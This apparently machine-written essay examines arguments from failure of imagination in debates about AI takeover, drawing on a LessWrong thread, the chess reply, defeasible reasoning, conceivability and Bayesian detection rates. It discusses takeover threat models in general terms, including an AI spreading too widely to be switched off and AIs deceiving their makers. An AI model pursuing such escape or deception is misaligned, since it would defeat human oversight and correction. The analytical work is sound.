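# Arguments from failure of imagination in debates about AI risk

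## The two arguments and how they meet

For more than a decade people have argued about whether an AI more capable than any human could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Many doubters say they cannot see how an AI would do it, and they treat this as a reason to think that it probably could not. Those who fear a catastrophe answer that nobody should expect to see how, just as a club chess player cannot predict a chess engine's moves but still loses to it.

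Both arguments appear within a few lines of each other in a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI risk is a standing topic. A member who writes as mukashi started the thread some time before February 2023 with a post called *We will be around in 30 years*. Mukashi grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability) is coming, will be extremely powerful, and might kill a great many people, but doubts that within ten or twenty years a single AGI would kill everyone before anyone could respond. Mukashi complains that nobody has supplied "a believable description of how this takes place". The stock answer is that an AGI will think of plans that humans can't, which mukashi calls technically true but too easy, since one can use it for almost anything.

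A commenter asked whether mukashi had ever spent five minutes thinking, as the AGI, about how to "wrest control of the lightcone from humans", the lightcone being everything that events on Earth could ever affect. The commenter also objected to the post's default assumption that a task is impossible until somebody describes in enough detail how to do it. Mukashi had tried the exercise, and the resulting plans had a high chance of ending with the AGI unplugged. Mukashi asked in turn whether the commenter had spent five minutes on reasons an AGI might fail. The commenter had, and said that every reason involved the AGI being stupider than the commenter, which is the same argument as the chess comparison.

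### Takeover, extinction and paths

The two of them are not quite discussing the same event. Mukashi's post is about killing everyone, fast. The commenter's question is about control.

From here on, a *takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It need not involve extinction. One participant in a later thread thought an AGI might keep people working for it for ten years, or a hundred thousand. Surveys often combine the two outcomes. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". We can't tell from that figure alone how many of them had extinction in mind. By contrast, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill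 Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy institute RAND, and his team counted only complete human extinction and set societal collapse aside.

Some people think that takeover leads to extinction in any case. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would still destroy all life that began on Earth. That may be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own defence. Showing that killing eight billion people is extraordinarily hard gives no reason to think that takeover is hard.

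In this report, *superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. General usage is looser, and the journalist Jesse Singal remarks in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term has no precise definition. Strategy matters here because the chess comparison is about planning, and because the LessWrong thread mostly concerns "AGI", which could be much weaker. One commenter who disagreed with mukashi's critics expected the first AGI to be hardly smarter than a single person. If an AI plans about as well as people do, then people's failure to find a plan is a fair guide to what the AI will find, at least until it has had far more time to look.

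Lastly, a *path* is a feasible sequence of steps from the present situation to takeover or extinction. Mukashi reports having plenty of ideas but none that look feasible. The existence of a path also doesn't imply that any AI would want to take it.

### The no-path argument

The doubter's reasoning, which will go by the name of the *no-path argument*, has this form:

1. We have looked for a path to takeover or extinction.
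2. We have found none.
3. If there were a path, we would probably have found it.
4. So there is probably no path.

Mukashi comes close to this in a follow-up post, *Why I don't believe in doom*. He argues that people's failure to come up with real plans suggests that such plans are not that easy, because absence of evidence is evidence of absence. This conclusion is milder than the one above, since "not that easy" leaves room for a hard path. Mukashi also leaves out the premise that a search would probably have succeeded, although the strength of the inference depends on it.

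The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates this form of reasoning with an example from the computer scientist Robert C. Moore. A man concludes that he has no sister because he would certainly know if he had one, and he knows of none. This is a good inference, since people nearly always know about their sisters. An inference of the same form about fourth cousins would be terrible.

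The LessWrong thread gives some reason to be careful in judging whether a path to takeover is more like a sister or a fourth cousin. Five minutes is a short search. The forum's moderators also discouraged members from brainstorming ways to end the world, because they considered such ideas dangerous, and one commenter agreed to delete a scenario after mukashi brought up the policy. Mukashi had seen that scenario and found it very unlikely. Still, when people on a forum hold back the plans they find most believable, not seeing a believable plan there is weaker evidence that none exists.

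Mukashi's own position also contains a tension. In the follow-up post, mukashi says that one probably can't tell beforehand a world headed for doom from one that isn't. But if the lack of real plans is evidence at all, then the two worlds do tend to differ beforehand in what people find when they look for such plans.

A more cautious version of the argument appears in the press. On 30 September 2026 a Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own*, quoted Vermeer as calling predictions of AI-driven extinction "prophecies" that all rest on "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold". Vermeer objects that nobody has shown a path to extinction, which is a much weaker claim than that there probably isn't one, and he and his colleagues had already conceded that they could not exclude extinction. Other doubters don't use the argument at all. Prospect's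 *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* mainly criticizes how the industry frames the subject and hardly discusses probabilities.

### The chess reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website gives the standard version of the reply under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* The example there is Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than its human opponents. Those opponents can't predict its moves, because doing so would require playing at least as well as Stockfish, but they can easily predict that it will win. This combination of ignorance about the moves and confidence about the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

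As an answer to the no-path argument, the *chess reply* comes to this:

1. The agent in question plans better than we do.
2. A better planner finds moves that we cannot find.
3. So our finding no path tells us little about whether there is one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better planner can still find something new when everybody knows the rules, as in chess. The rules determine which games are possible, but no player, not even Stockfish, can work out everything that follows from them. A stronger player knows more of these consequences. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, it is sensible to suspect that one has missed something in the position. By the same reasoning, someone could know all the relevant physics and understand fairly well how governments work, and still not know what a cleverer agent could do with the same facts.

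People dispute the premise that the agent would plan better. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (late September 2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence is not a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He described any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of GPT models has been smarter than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores.

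Alexander has the stronger argument on whether "smarter" means anything. If abilities rise together, a system that has overtaken people at mathematics and software will probably be good at planning as well. But a correlation between test scores doesn't answer the point about experiment. Another commenter in mukashi's thread made the same point about new physical technology, arguing that it takes repeated trials with real objects, that many of these trials fail, and that no amount of thought removes the need for them.

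The premise that a better planner finds moves we cannot holds only if such moves exist. *Why I don’t believe in doom* gives an example from Go, where a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, started with twenty stones, Mukashi claims that not even a godlike opponent with infinite computing power could beat it. Mukashi offers no proof of this, but the general point holds without it. Superior skill helps an agent find a winning path if there is one, but some positions are lost no matter who plays them.

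### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock drew a distinction that helps in judging how much the chess reply weakens the no-path argument. He studied defeasible reasoning, in which the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can force us to withdraw the conclusion.

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example about swans. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not. His word is a reason to think the conclusion false, which Pollock calls a *rebutting* defeater. Simon, whom everyone trusts, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This is a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but not a reason to believe that every swan is white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Simon's claim is an *undercutting* defeater, which removes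 the evidence's support for a conclusion without showing whether the conclusion is true.

The chess reply, as set out above, undercuts the argument from failure of imagination by giving a reason to doubt that people would have found a path to takeover if there were one. Someone who accepts the reply should go back to roughly what they thought before anybody searched, and they still have any other grounds they had for thinking takeover unlikely. A rebuttal would have to give a reason to believe that a path exists, such as a worked-out plan that survived serious attempts to find a flaw in it.

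Pollock adds that rebuttal, unlike undercutting, works in both directions. If one reliable witness reports rain and another reports none, each report is a reason against the other, and without further information the listener should hold no view about the weather. But Herbert can't answer Simon's warning by repeating that some swans aren't white, and a doubter can't answer the chess reply by repeating that no path has come to mind. The doubter has to undercut the chess reply itself. If Simon turned out to be a liar, Herbert's word would count again. Similarly, if Pinker were right that there is no such thing as an all-round better planner, the failure to find a path would regain much of its force.

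### Two uses of the chess reply

Sometimes the people who make the chess reply mean only that the doubter's inference fails. Often they mean a great deal more. Yudkowsky and Soares continue from Stockfish to the claim that the smarter an AI is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will reach whatever destination it was steering toward. That is a forecast of success. To get from there to takeover, one needs something like the following:

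1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. It will steer toward an outcome that requires taking control away from humans.
3. At least one path is open to it, given where it starts and what it can get hold of.
4. Nobody, including people with AIs of their own, will stop it in time.
5. So it will probably take over.

None of these premises follows from the fact that the AI's moves are hard to foresee, since a grandmaster's moves are hard to foresee even in a hopeless position. The rules of chess largely supply the corresponding premises by making the players opponents and giving them equal pieces, but outside chess someone has to argue for each premise.

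Mukashi's objection that the argument is too easy to make therefore applies to its use as a forecast, but mostly not to its use as an undercutter. As a forecast, "it will think of something" would support predicting victory for the cleverer side in any contest, including those it has no way to win. As an undercutter, it claims only that people are poor judges of what a far better planner could find. Proponents slide quite easily from the second use to the first. A commenter in *We will be around in 30 years* found it obvious that "with sufficient cognitive power one can do ridiculous things", and considered further argument superfluous. Doubters also go too far when they notice that the forecast lacks a premise and conclude that the no-path argument works again. They have shown only that the other side hasn't proved its case either.

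### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the open questions are about evidence. One is whether the searches people have made would have found a path if one existed. Another is whether skill wins as reliably in the real world as it does in chess.

The rest are about the AI's position, and the LessWrong thread made more progress on these than its tone suggests. One commenter held that a superintelligence could trivially get resources, and mukashi replied that they had found a crux, a point on which the whole disagreement depends. Detection was another crux. Mukashi thought an AI would have to do everything without raising an alarm, while the commenter thought discovery would hardly matter once the AI had spread too widely for anyone to switch it off.

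mukashi turned out to care most about the speed of a takeover. If it takes years rather than weeks, mukashi argued, people can build other AIs in the meantime and use them to work on safety. Others replied that those AIs would deceive their makers, or that making an AI safe takes longer than defeating humanity.

They also disagreed about how many tries the AI gets. Several commenters reasoned like computer security staff, who must stop every attack while the attacker needs only one to work. Mukashi answered that a failed attack invites retaliation, and that an AI clever enough to win would know this and might not attack at all.

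## What it shows that someone cannot imagine something

Mukashi tried to think of a feasible path to extinction and found none. The no-path argument combines this fact about mukashi with similar facts about other people to reach a conclusion about what an AI could do. Philosophers have worked more on the opposite step, from "I can conceive of it" to "it is possible", but their distinctions help with both.

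### Drawing a blank and seeing that it cannot be

In a 1993 paper on whether conceivability is a guide to possibility, the philosopher Stephen Yablo sorted propositions by what happens when someone tries to imagine them. A proposition is conceivable for people who can imagine a world that they take to make it true, and inconceivable for them if it seems false in every world they can imagine. Many propositions are neither, and Yablo called these undecidable. One is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Anyone can imagine mathematicians announcing a counterexample, but mathematicians make mistakes, and nobody can imagine the number itself in enough detail to see that it is a counterexample. Nobody can see that such a number is impossible, either.

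People say "I can't imagine it" about both the inconceivable and the undecidable. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists a liquid wine bottle among the simple impossibilities that people know about, and anyone who thinks about one for a moment sees what is wrong with it. Hardly anyone who doubts that AI could take over claims to see a problem with the idea in this way. They couldn't think of a way for it to happen, or the plans they thought of didn't work. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett gave the name "Philosophers' Syndrome" to "mistaking a failure of the imagination for an insight into necessity".

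David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, distinguished two kinds of conceivability in 2002. A statement is *negatively* conceivable when reasoning alone doesn't rule it out. It is *positively* conceivable when someone can imagine a coherent situation in which it is true, meaning one that never leads to a contradiction however many details are filled in. Takeover is almost trivially conceivable in the negative sense, since the idea contains no contradiction. Mukashi was asking for a detailed description, which is much closer to positive conceivability. The two sides talk past each other because one person can call takeover conceivable in the first sense while another calls it inconceivable in the second, without either being wrong about what they have managed to imagine.

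Even positive conceivability is far from enough to show that a path exists. Chalmers was interested in metaphysical possibility, which the laws of nature do not restrict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*. He pointed out that one can conceive of an object moving faster than a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light, though this is physically impossible. A path has to be consistent with the laws of nature and start from the computers, governments and factories that exist now.

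### Incredulity and ignorance

Someone who makes an *argument from incredulity* concludes that something is false because they can't see how it could be true. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins gives the example of a bishop who couldn't see why polar bears would have evolved white fur, since nothing hunts them. White fur helps the bears because it makes them harder for seals, their prey, to see. The bishop was right that he couldn't think of an explanation, but this wasn't evidence about how the bears got their fur.

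The *argument from ignorance* concludes that something isn't so because nobody has shown that it is. It relies on a general lack of evidence rather than on one person's failure to imagine something. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) gives the traditional example of the problem with this reasoning, which is that it supports opposite conclusions: God doesn't exist because nobody has proved that God does, and God exists because nobody has proved otherwise. In debates about AI, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that an AI can't take over, because nobody has shown how it could, and also that it can, because nobody has shown that it can't.

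Textbooks therefore used to list the argument as a fallacy. The logician Douglas Walton spent decades arguing that this is too harsh, at greatest length in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995). His standard example of a good one is that the fungicide quintozene doesn't harm people, because nobody has proved that it does. As *Conceptualizing fallacies* explains, this works because toxicologists have tested quintozene, and we can add the premise that the tests would have found evidence of harm if it were harmful. The conclusion then rests partly on something we know.

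Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, boiled this down to a short scheme:

1. We have no trustworthy evidence for p.
2. If p were true, we could reasonably expect to have some.
3. So p is not true.

The conclusion is provisional, and anyone who hears the argument can ask whether the evidence is missing and whether we should have expected to have it. Hinton thinks that the disagreement will usually be about the expectation, which is also where the inference about a sister differed from the one about fourth cousins. We can't conclude that Aristotle never discussed a question merely because his surviving works don't mention it, since we know that some of his works are lost. But if a timetable shows no train at 4:15, we can conclude that there isn't one. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* uses timetables to illustrate the *closed world assumption*, the assumption that a body of information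 is complete.

Replacing p with "there is a path to takeover" gives the no-path argument. Its third premise, that we would probably have found a path if there were one, is the expectation that Hinton's scheme requires. No timetable lists the paths to takeover, but they aren't necessarily like Aristotle's lost works, because we can expect to have found a path to a greater or lesser degree. A search's *detection rate* is the probability that it would have found a path if there were one, and the lower that rate, the weaker the argument.

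Some doubters would object that extraordinary claims carry the burden of proof. Fallacy Files has an example that supports them. If someone claims without evidence that the president is a shape-shifting reptilian alien from another dimension, it is no fallacy to conclude that he probably isn't. But that claim was wildly improbable before anybody asked for evidence. People disagree partly about whether takeover by a superintelligence also starts out wildly improbable, so a doubter can't simply assume that it does.

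*Conceptualizing fallacies* contrasts Walton's account with that of the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who hold that people who argue from ignorance forget the option of having no view. Someone who fails to defend a claim ought to withdraw it, but this doesn't establish the opposite claim, just as an acquittal means that the prosecution hasn't proved guilt, not that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, Vermeer's complaint in the Los Angeles Times that predictions of extinction rest on untestable assumptions challenges the support for those predictions without showing that they are false.

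Walton also counted a different case as a reasonable argument from ignorance: someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded. This argument has no premise that evidence would have turned up if the gun were loaded, since a loaded gun looks the same as an unloaded one. Hinton objects that people in this position infer only that the gun might be loaded, and act accordingly. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, however, defends some such arguments from ignorance as cogent, even though we would not necessarily have known the truth of the matter.

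I think Hinton has the better of this, at least where the question is what to believe. <br>

Proponents often follow the gun rule in arguing that because nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe, we should treat it as dangerous. That may be excellent advice, but it doesn't make takeover any more probable. Applying the rule also requires deciding whose bad consequences count. *Conceptualizing fallacies* cites the McCarthy hearings, where people were accused of communism because nothing in the files disproved it, and where the accused bore the consequences. Building a superintelligence could be a disaster, but giving one up could deprive people of cures, so anyone trying to avoid the worst outcome still has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

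### Three grades of "I cannot see how"

A doubter who says "I cannot see how" may be giving a *bare report* that nothing comes to mind, or describing a *failed search*, in which someone looked seriously and found nothing. Or the doubter may be pointing to a *named obstacle*, something specific that would prevent the outcome.

A well-known bare report of failed imagination comes from September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about it in The Times and was annoyed, because he didn't see how Rutherford could know what somebody else might invent. That autumn Szilard thought of a way to do it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year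 before, and because neutrons have no electric charge, nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself.

Rutherford had a slightly better reason for dismissing atomic power than his reputation suggests. When physicists fire protons at atoms, nearly all of them miss, so the experiment uses far more energy than it releases. This was true of the experiments he had in mind, but his conclusion about atomic power in general also assumed that there was no other method. His only evidence for that was that he couldn't think of one. Few people were in a better position to do so, since Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, worked in his laboratory.

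Szilard's next five years are a good example of a failed search. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain it, and experimented with beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. He later recalled that examining all ninety-two elements had seemed rather boring, and that he had hoped to raise money and hire somebody to do it. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, and suggested withdrawing it. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear sign that the uranium nucleus splits. Szilard soon asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

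His failure was stronger evidence than Rutherford's inability to imagine a way, because he badly wanted to succeed and knew what he was looking for. Even without knowing how the story ended, we can tell that it was still weak evidence, because he had left most of the elements unexamined. A failed search is informative only if we know where the searchers looked. For AI takeover, we would need to know what people on LessWrong considered in the five minutes they spent on the exercise, and also which scenarios they kept to themselves.

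An argument that names a specific obstacle need not depend on what anyone can imagine. A perpetual motion machine, for example, would give out more energy than it takes in, which would violate the conservation of energy. Someone who knows this can reject a design without finding the faulty part, and can also rule out every design that nobody has drawn yet. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining such machines in 1775, some seventy years before physicists stated the law in general form. The chess reply does not apply here, because if the law holds, no working design exists.

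A named obstacle rules something out only if it is real and blocks every route. Rutherford's was real but blocked only the route he knew. In the AI debate, one named obstacle is that new physical technology takes repeated trials with real objects. Another is Pinker's point that intelligence can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Both claims are probably true. But an AI that gained power by persuading people or breaking into existing machines wouldn't need to invent new physical technology, and an AI that did need experiments could presumably run some. As they stand, these obstacles seem more like reasons to think a takeover would be slower and have fewer possible routes than reasons to think it won't happen.

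### Clarke and Turing on what could never be done

Arthur C. Clarke, the novelist and science writer, collected mistaken claims that something was impossible in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them by the kind of error. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see, or won't accept, what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but doesn't allow for the possibility that a vital fact is still undiscovered.

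One of his examples of a failure of nerve includes a calculation. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemist, argued that nobody could shoot an object to the moon. Lifting a gram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, and a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so the explosive couldn't even lift itself out. The arithmetic is right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. It can burn near the ground and give its energy to a much smaller payload. The obstacle Bickerton calculated therefore didn't block the route that rockets later took.

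Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that we would never learn what the stars are made of. A generation later, chemists learned to work it out from starlight. Clarke also classed Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as a failure of imagination. This seems right insofar as uranium fission was still undiscovered in 1933, but the neutron was already known, so the case is also partly what Clarke called a failure of nerve, a refusal to accept where known facts lead.

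Proponents accuse doubters of both failures of nerve and failures of imagination. A proponent who alleges a failure of nerve should be able to present the known facts and show where they lead, as Clarke could with rockets. A proponent who alleges a failure of imagination has no such facts to present and can only say that a vital fact may be undiscovered. One can say this against any claim of impossibility, including the claim that perpetual motion is impossible, so by itself it is no reason to doubt one such claim more than another.

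Alan Turing addressed a version of this problem specific to machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that people would grant that a machine could do everything mentioned so far, then insist that it could never do X. He listed some of their suggestions for X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

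Turing noticed that people seldom supported these claims, and he guessed that the claims came from people's experience with machines. A person has seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines are like that. Turing thought this was induction from a bad sample. He remarked that most English children could decide on the same grounds that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had observed came from the very small storage capacity of the machines they knew.

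Turing gave different answers to different items on his list of things people said machines could never do. He thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused mechanical faults with false conclusions. A machine that works perfectly can still reach a false conclusion, for instance by generalizing from too few cases. He thought that someone might perhaps build a machine to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that the attempt would be idiotic.

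Turing's diagnosis fits one kind of doubt about AI takeover well. Anyone who can't picture an AI seizing control because no computer has ever done anything like it is generalizing from computers that weren't superintelligent. In Pollock's terms, Turing's argument undercuts that generalization but doesn't rebut it. It removes a bad reason for thinking that a machine will never do X without showing that one will, and for most values of X somebody still had to build a machine that could do it.

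### What lists of failed predictions leave out

People who worry about AI often tell stories of experts who wrongly called something impossible, and Rutherford is a favourite example. These stories suggest that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong. Clarke openly drew that conclusion in what he later called his first law, which holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong".

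A list of failures can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Suppose that a book contains thirty impossibility claims that events refuted. If experts made forty such claims altogether, they were wrong three times out of four, but if they made three thousand, they were wrong one time in a hundred. The book would be the same in both cases because it includes only the refuted claims.

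People collect mistaken claims that something can't be done because they are amusing, and they leave out the claims that were correct. Mathematicians long suspected that nobody could square the circle with ruler and compass, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved them right in 1882. Chemists who stopped trying to turn lead into gold with furnaces and acids were also right. Even an honest collector would face a further bias. A single machine can refute the claim that nobody will ever build it, but short of a proof or a law of nature, no event can confirm the claim. To get an error rate, one would have to gather claims as people made them, including the dull ones, and check them all at a date fixed in advance.

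The same goes for the lists doubters like to cite of prophets who wrongly announced the end of the world. Those lists have the further defect that they could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

Lists of failures show that a great physicist's inability to see how something could be done doesn't prove it impossible, though one example is enough to show that. They also show how people went wrong, so a doubter can check whether the obstacle blocks every route, which Rutherford's didn't, and whether the calculation assumes something unnecessary, as Bickerton's did.

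### What proponents can and cannot picture

Proponents of AI risk arguments also rely on their imaginations. Many can vividly picture an AI takeover, but that does not show that one could happen.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued against this kind of inference in *Modal Epistemology* (1998). *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* retells his example about transparent iron. A scientist accepts the Nobel Prize before a cheering audience, thanks everyone who helped develop transparent iron, and holds up something that looks like a sheet of glass. Imagining this scene isn't enough to imagine transparent iron, because the same scene could be a parody staged by scientists or a conspiracy to fool the public. To rule these out, you would have to imagine much more, presumably including how iron could let light through, which the scene leaves out.

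A story in which an AI copies itself across the internet, gains control of the factories and leaves humanity helpless may not explain how the AI succeeds. "Gains control of the factories" describes only the success. A reader may picture the world after this has happened without picturing how the AI did it while the owners were trying to stop it.

People can be wrong even about what they have imagined. Dennett made this point about zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but have no consciousness. If zombies behave exactly like us, he argued, they must be just as likely as we are to start talking about minds. Philosophers who forget this have imagined something other than zombies, and he thought such lapses make zombies seem "less preposterous than they are". Similarly, someone trying to imagine an AI takeover of the actual world may instead imagine a world where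 humans have stopped reacting.

Vallicella, in *notes on van inwagen on modal epistemology*, quotes van Inwagen as saying that "we do know a lot of modal propositions", meaning propositions about what is possible or necessary. For example, we know that a table could have stood two feet to the left. But van Inwagen thought we have no way to judge possibilities remote from ordinary experience, such as disembodied souls. He compared philosophers to people in prescientific times who were good at judging the distance of nearby things and so felt confident about the distance of the stars. He claimed that this scepticism follows from Yablo's account of conceivability. Hawke (2009), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, defends that claim, while Beverley, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, denies it.

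AI takeover is an awkward case for this scheme because its parts are familiar but the whole is not. People break into computers, blackmail officials and stage coups, so we know that each of these is possible. But a machine taking over the whole world is remote from anything in our experience, and knowing that each part is possible doesn't tell us that they can be combined against opposition. The remoteness doesn't help the doubter either, because judging a takeover impossible would require reliable judgment about something just as remote.

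Many proponents say that no law of nature forbids a takeover, rather than relying on pictures of one. Van Inwagen also has an analogy that fits this argument. Suppose a map marks some islands as uninhabitable but doesn't claim to mark them all. If an island has no mark, you have learned very little about it, and certainly not that you could live there. He was writing about the step from "not contradictory" to "possible", but the step from "not forbidden by any law we know" to "feasible from here" has the same weakness.

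Adler (1998), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, describes how people mistakenly move from "nobody has proved that p is false" to "p is possible", and then to "it is reasonable to believe p". He attributes much of the argument's persuasive force to slippery uses of the word "possible". When a proponent says that a superintelligence could take over, this may mean only that, for all anyone knows, there is a way for it to do so, or it may mean that there actually is a way. People readily grant the first claim, since denying it would take a proof, and they may later find that they have agreed to the second.

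Proponents also make a no-path argument, about defences. They have looked for a way to stop a superintelligence and found none, so they conclude that there probably is none. The LessWrong commenter spent five minutes thinking of reasons an AGI might fail, and all of them required it to be stupid. It would be odd to accept this short, failed search for defences at face value while discounting mukashi's search for paths.

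A proponent can instead try to name an obstacle, by arguing that a superintelligence can think of any defence that people can think of, and prepare for it. But some defences don't depend on surprise. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed ciphers to be secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Mukashi's twenty-stone handicap in Go is also fully visible to the player who has to overcome it. Whether humans could arrange anything comparable against a superintelligence is an open question, and someone's inability to imagine how they would do it doesn't show that they couldn't.

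## When failing to find a path is evidence that none exists

How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought a path was before the search, and on how likely the search was to find a path if one existed. Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for combining the two.

Call the starting probability p and the detection rate d. A search can come back empty because there is a path and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no path, which has probability 1 − p. To get the probability that a path exists after an empty search, divide the probability of a missed path by the total probability of coming back empty:

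p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This is a special case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The path probabilities and detection rates below are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them for AI takeover.

Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that a path exists can picture 1,000 worlds, 500 of which contain one. A search with a detection rate of 0.05 finds the path in 25 of those 500 worlds and misses it in 475. It also finds nothing in the 500 worlds without a path. If the searchers report that they found nothing, the probability of a path is therefore 475 out of 975, or about 0.49, so they have learned almost nothing. With a detection rate of 0.9, the search would miss the path in only 50 worlds, and the same report would lower the probability to 50 out of 550, or about 0.09.

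The conclusion also depends on how probable a path seemed before the search. If a search with a 0.9 chance of detecting an existing path finds none, someone who began with a probability of 0.9 that a path exists should still be at about 0.47, while someone who began at 0.1 should be near 0.01. They can agree entirely about the quality of the search and still disagree about whether there is a path.

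The formula assumes that searchers never mistake a bad plan for a path. If they would report a false path half the time when none exists, then finding nothing in the search with a detection rate of 0.9 lowers the probability of a path from 0.5 to only about 0.17. Searchers who are easily impressed by plans are somewhat unlikely to report nothing even if there is no path, so their silence is weaker evidence that none exists.

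### Absence of evidence

Whenever the detection rate is above zero, an empty search lowers the probability that the thing exists, at least slightly. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong in those cases if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested reading it charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. In his example, finding a fossil intermediate between two species strongly favours the view that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one favours the opposite view only slightly, because few organisms leave fossils and people have found few of those.

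Yudkowsky, who makes the chess reply, accepts the same rule. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, he also uses the example of gaps in the fossil record, and grants that failing to see something that was unlikely to show up anyway is very weak evidence, "though it is evidence nonetheless". He points out that the probability you assign before a search always lies between the probability you would assign if it succeeded and the one you would assign if it failed. So a proponent who would become more confident if they saw a good takeover plan has to become at least a little less confident when people look for one and don't find it.

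The two sides therefore disagree about d, not about logic. In Pollock's terms, someone who undercuts the no-path argument is arguing that d is low. If d were zero, the formula would leave the starting probability unchanged.

Sober also insisted on describing the evidence in full. "No path found" leaves out detail from what mukashi reported, which was that the plans had a high chance of ending with the AGI unplugged. If every plan people think of fails at the first step, that seems to be evidence against a path, but if many plans would work apart from one awkward step, a reader might reasonably think a path more likely than before, even though nobody found one.

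### Looking for viruses on a needle

Suppose a doctor drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it closely and concludes that there are no viruses on it because he sees none. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra (1984), in *The Humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a condition that explains what is wrong with this. You may say that something appears to be so only if it is reasonable to believe that, if it were not so, your situation would probably be different in some way you could notice. The doctor's conclusion fails this condition because the needle would look the same to him with viruses on it. But if he looked at the instrument tray and saw no coffee mug, he could conclude that there was none, since he would probably have seen one if it were there.

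Wykstra called this the Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA, and devised it to answer the argument that God doesn't exist because nobody can see a good reason for much of the world's suffering. Philosophers call the step from "we see none" to "there is none" a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see, and the condition is meant to pick out the bad ones. It isn't specific to religion, and historians use it all the time. In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine mention a man who told the biblical scholar F. F. Bruce he was worried that no documents of the time outside the New Testament confirmed the life of Jesus. Bruce asked him which writers of the first fifty years he would expect to have done so.

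Wykstra and Perrine also give a probabilistic version of the condition, in which evidence can strongly support a hypothesis only if the probability of getting that evidence would be below 0.5 if the hypothesis were false. In the no-path argument, the hypothesis is that no path exists, and the evidence is a search that finds none. If a path does exist, the probability of finding none is 1 − d, so the detection rate d must be above 0.5.

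They intend this as a minimum. They call evidence strong if it moves a person from no opinion, a probability of around 0.5, to outright belief, which they put at roughly 0.99. A detection rate of 0.5 would lower the probability of a path only from 0.5 to one third. Lowering it to 0.01 takes a detection rate of about 0.99, so someone who becomes sure that no path exists because they failed to find one is claiming that their search would almost certainly have found any path that existed.

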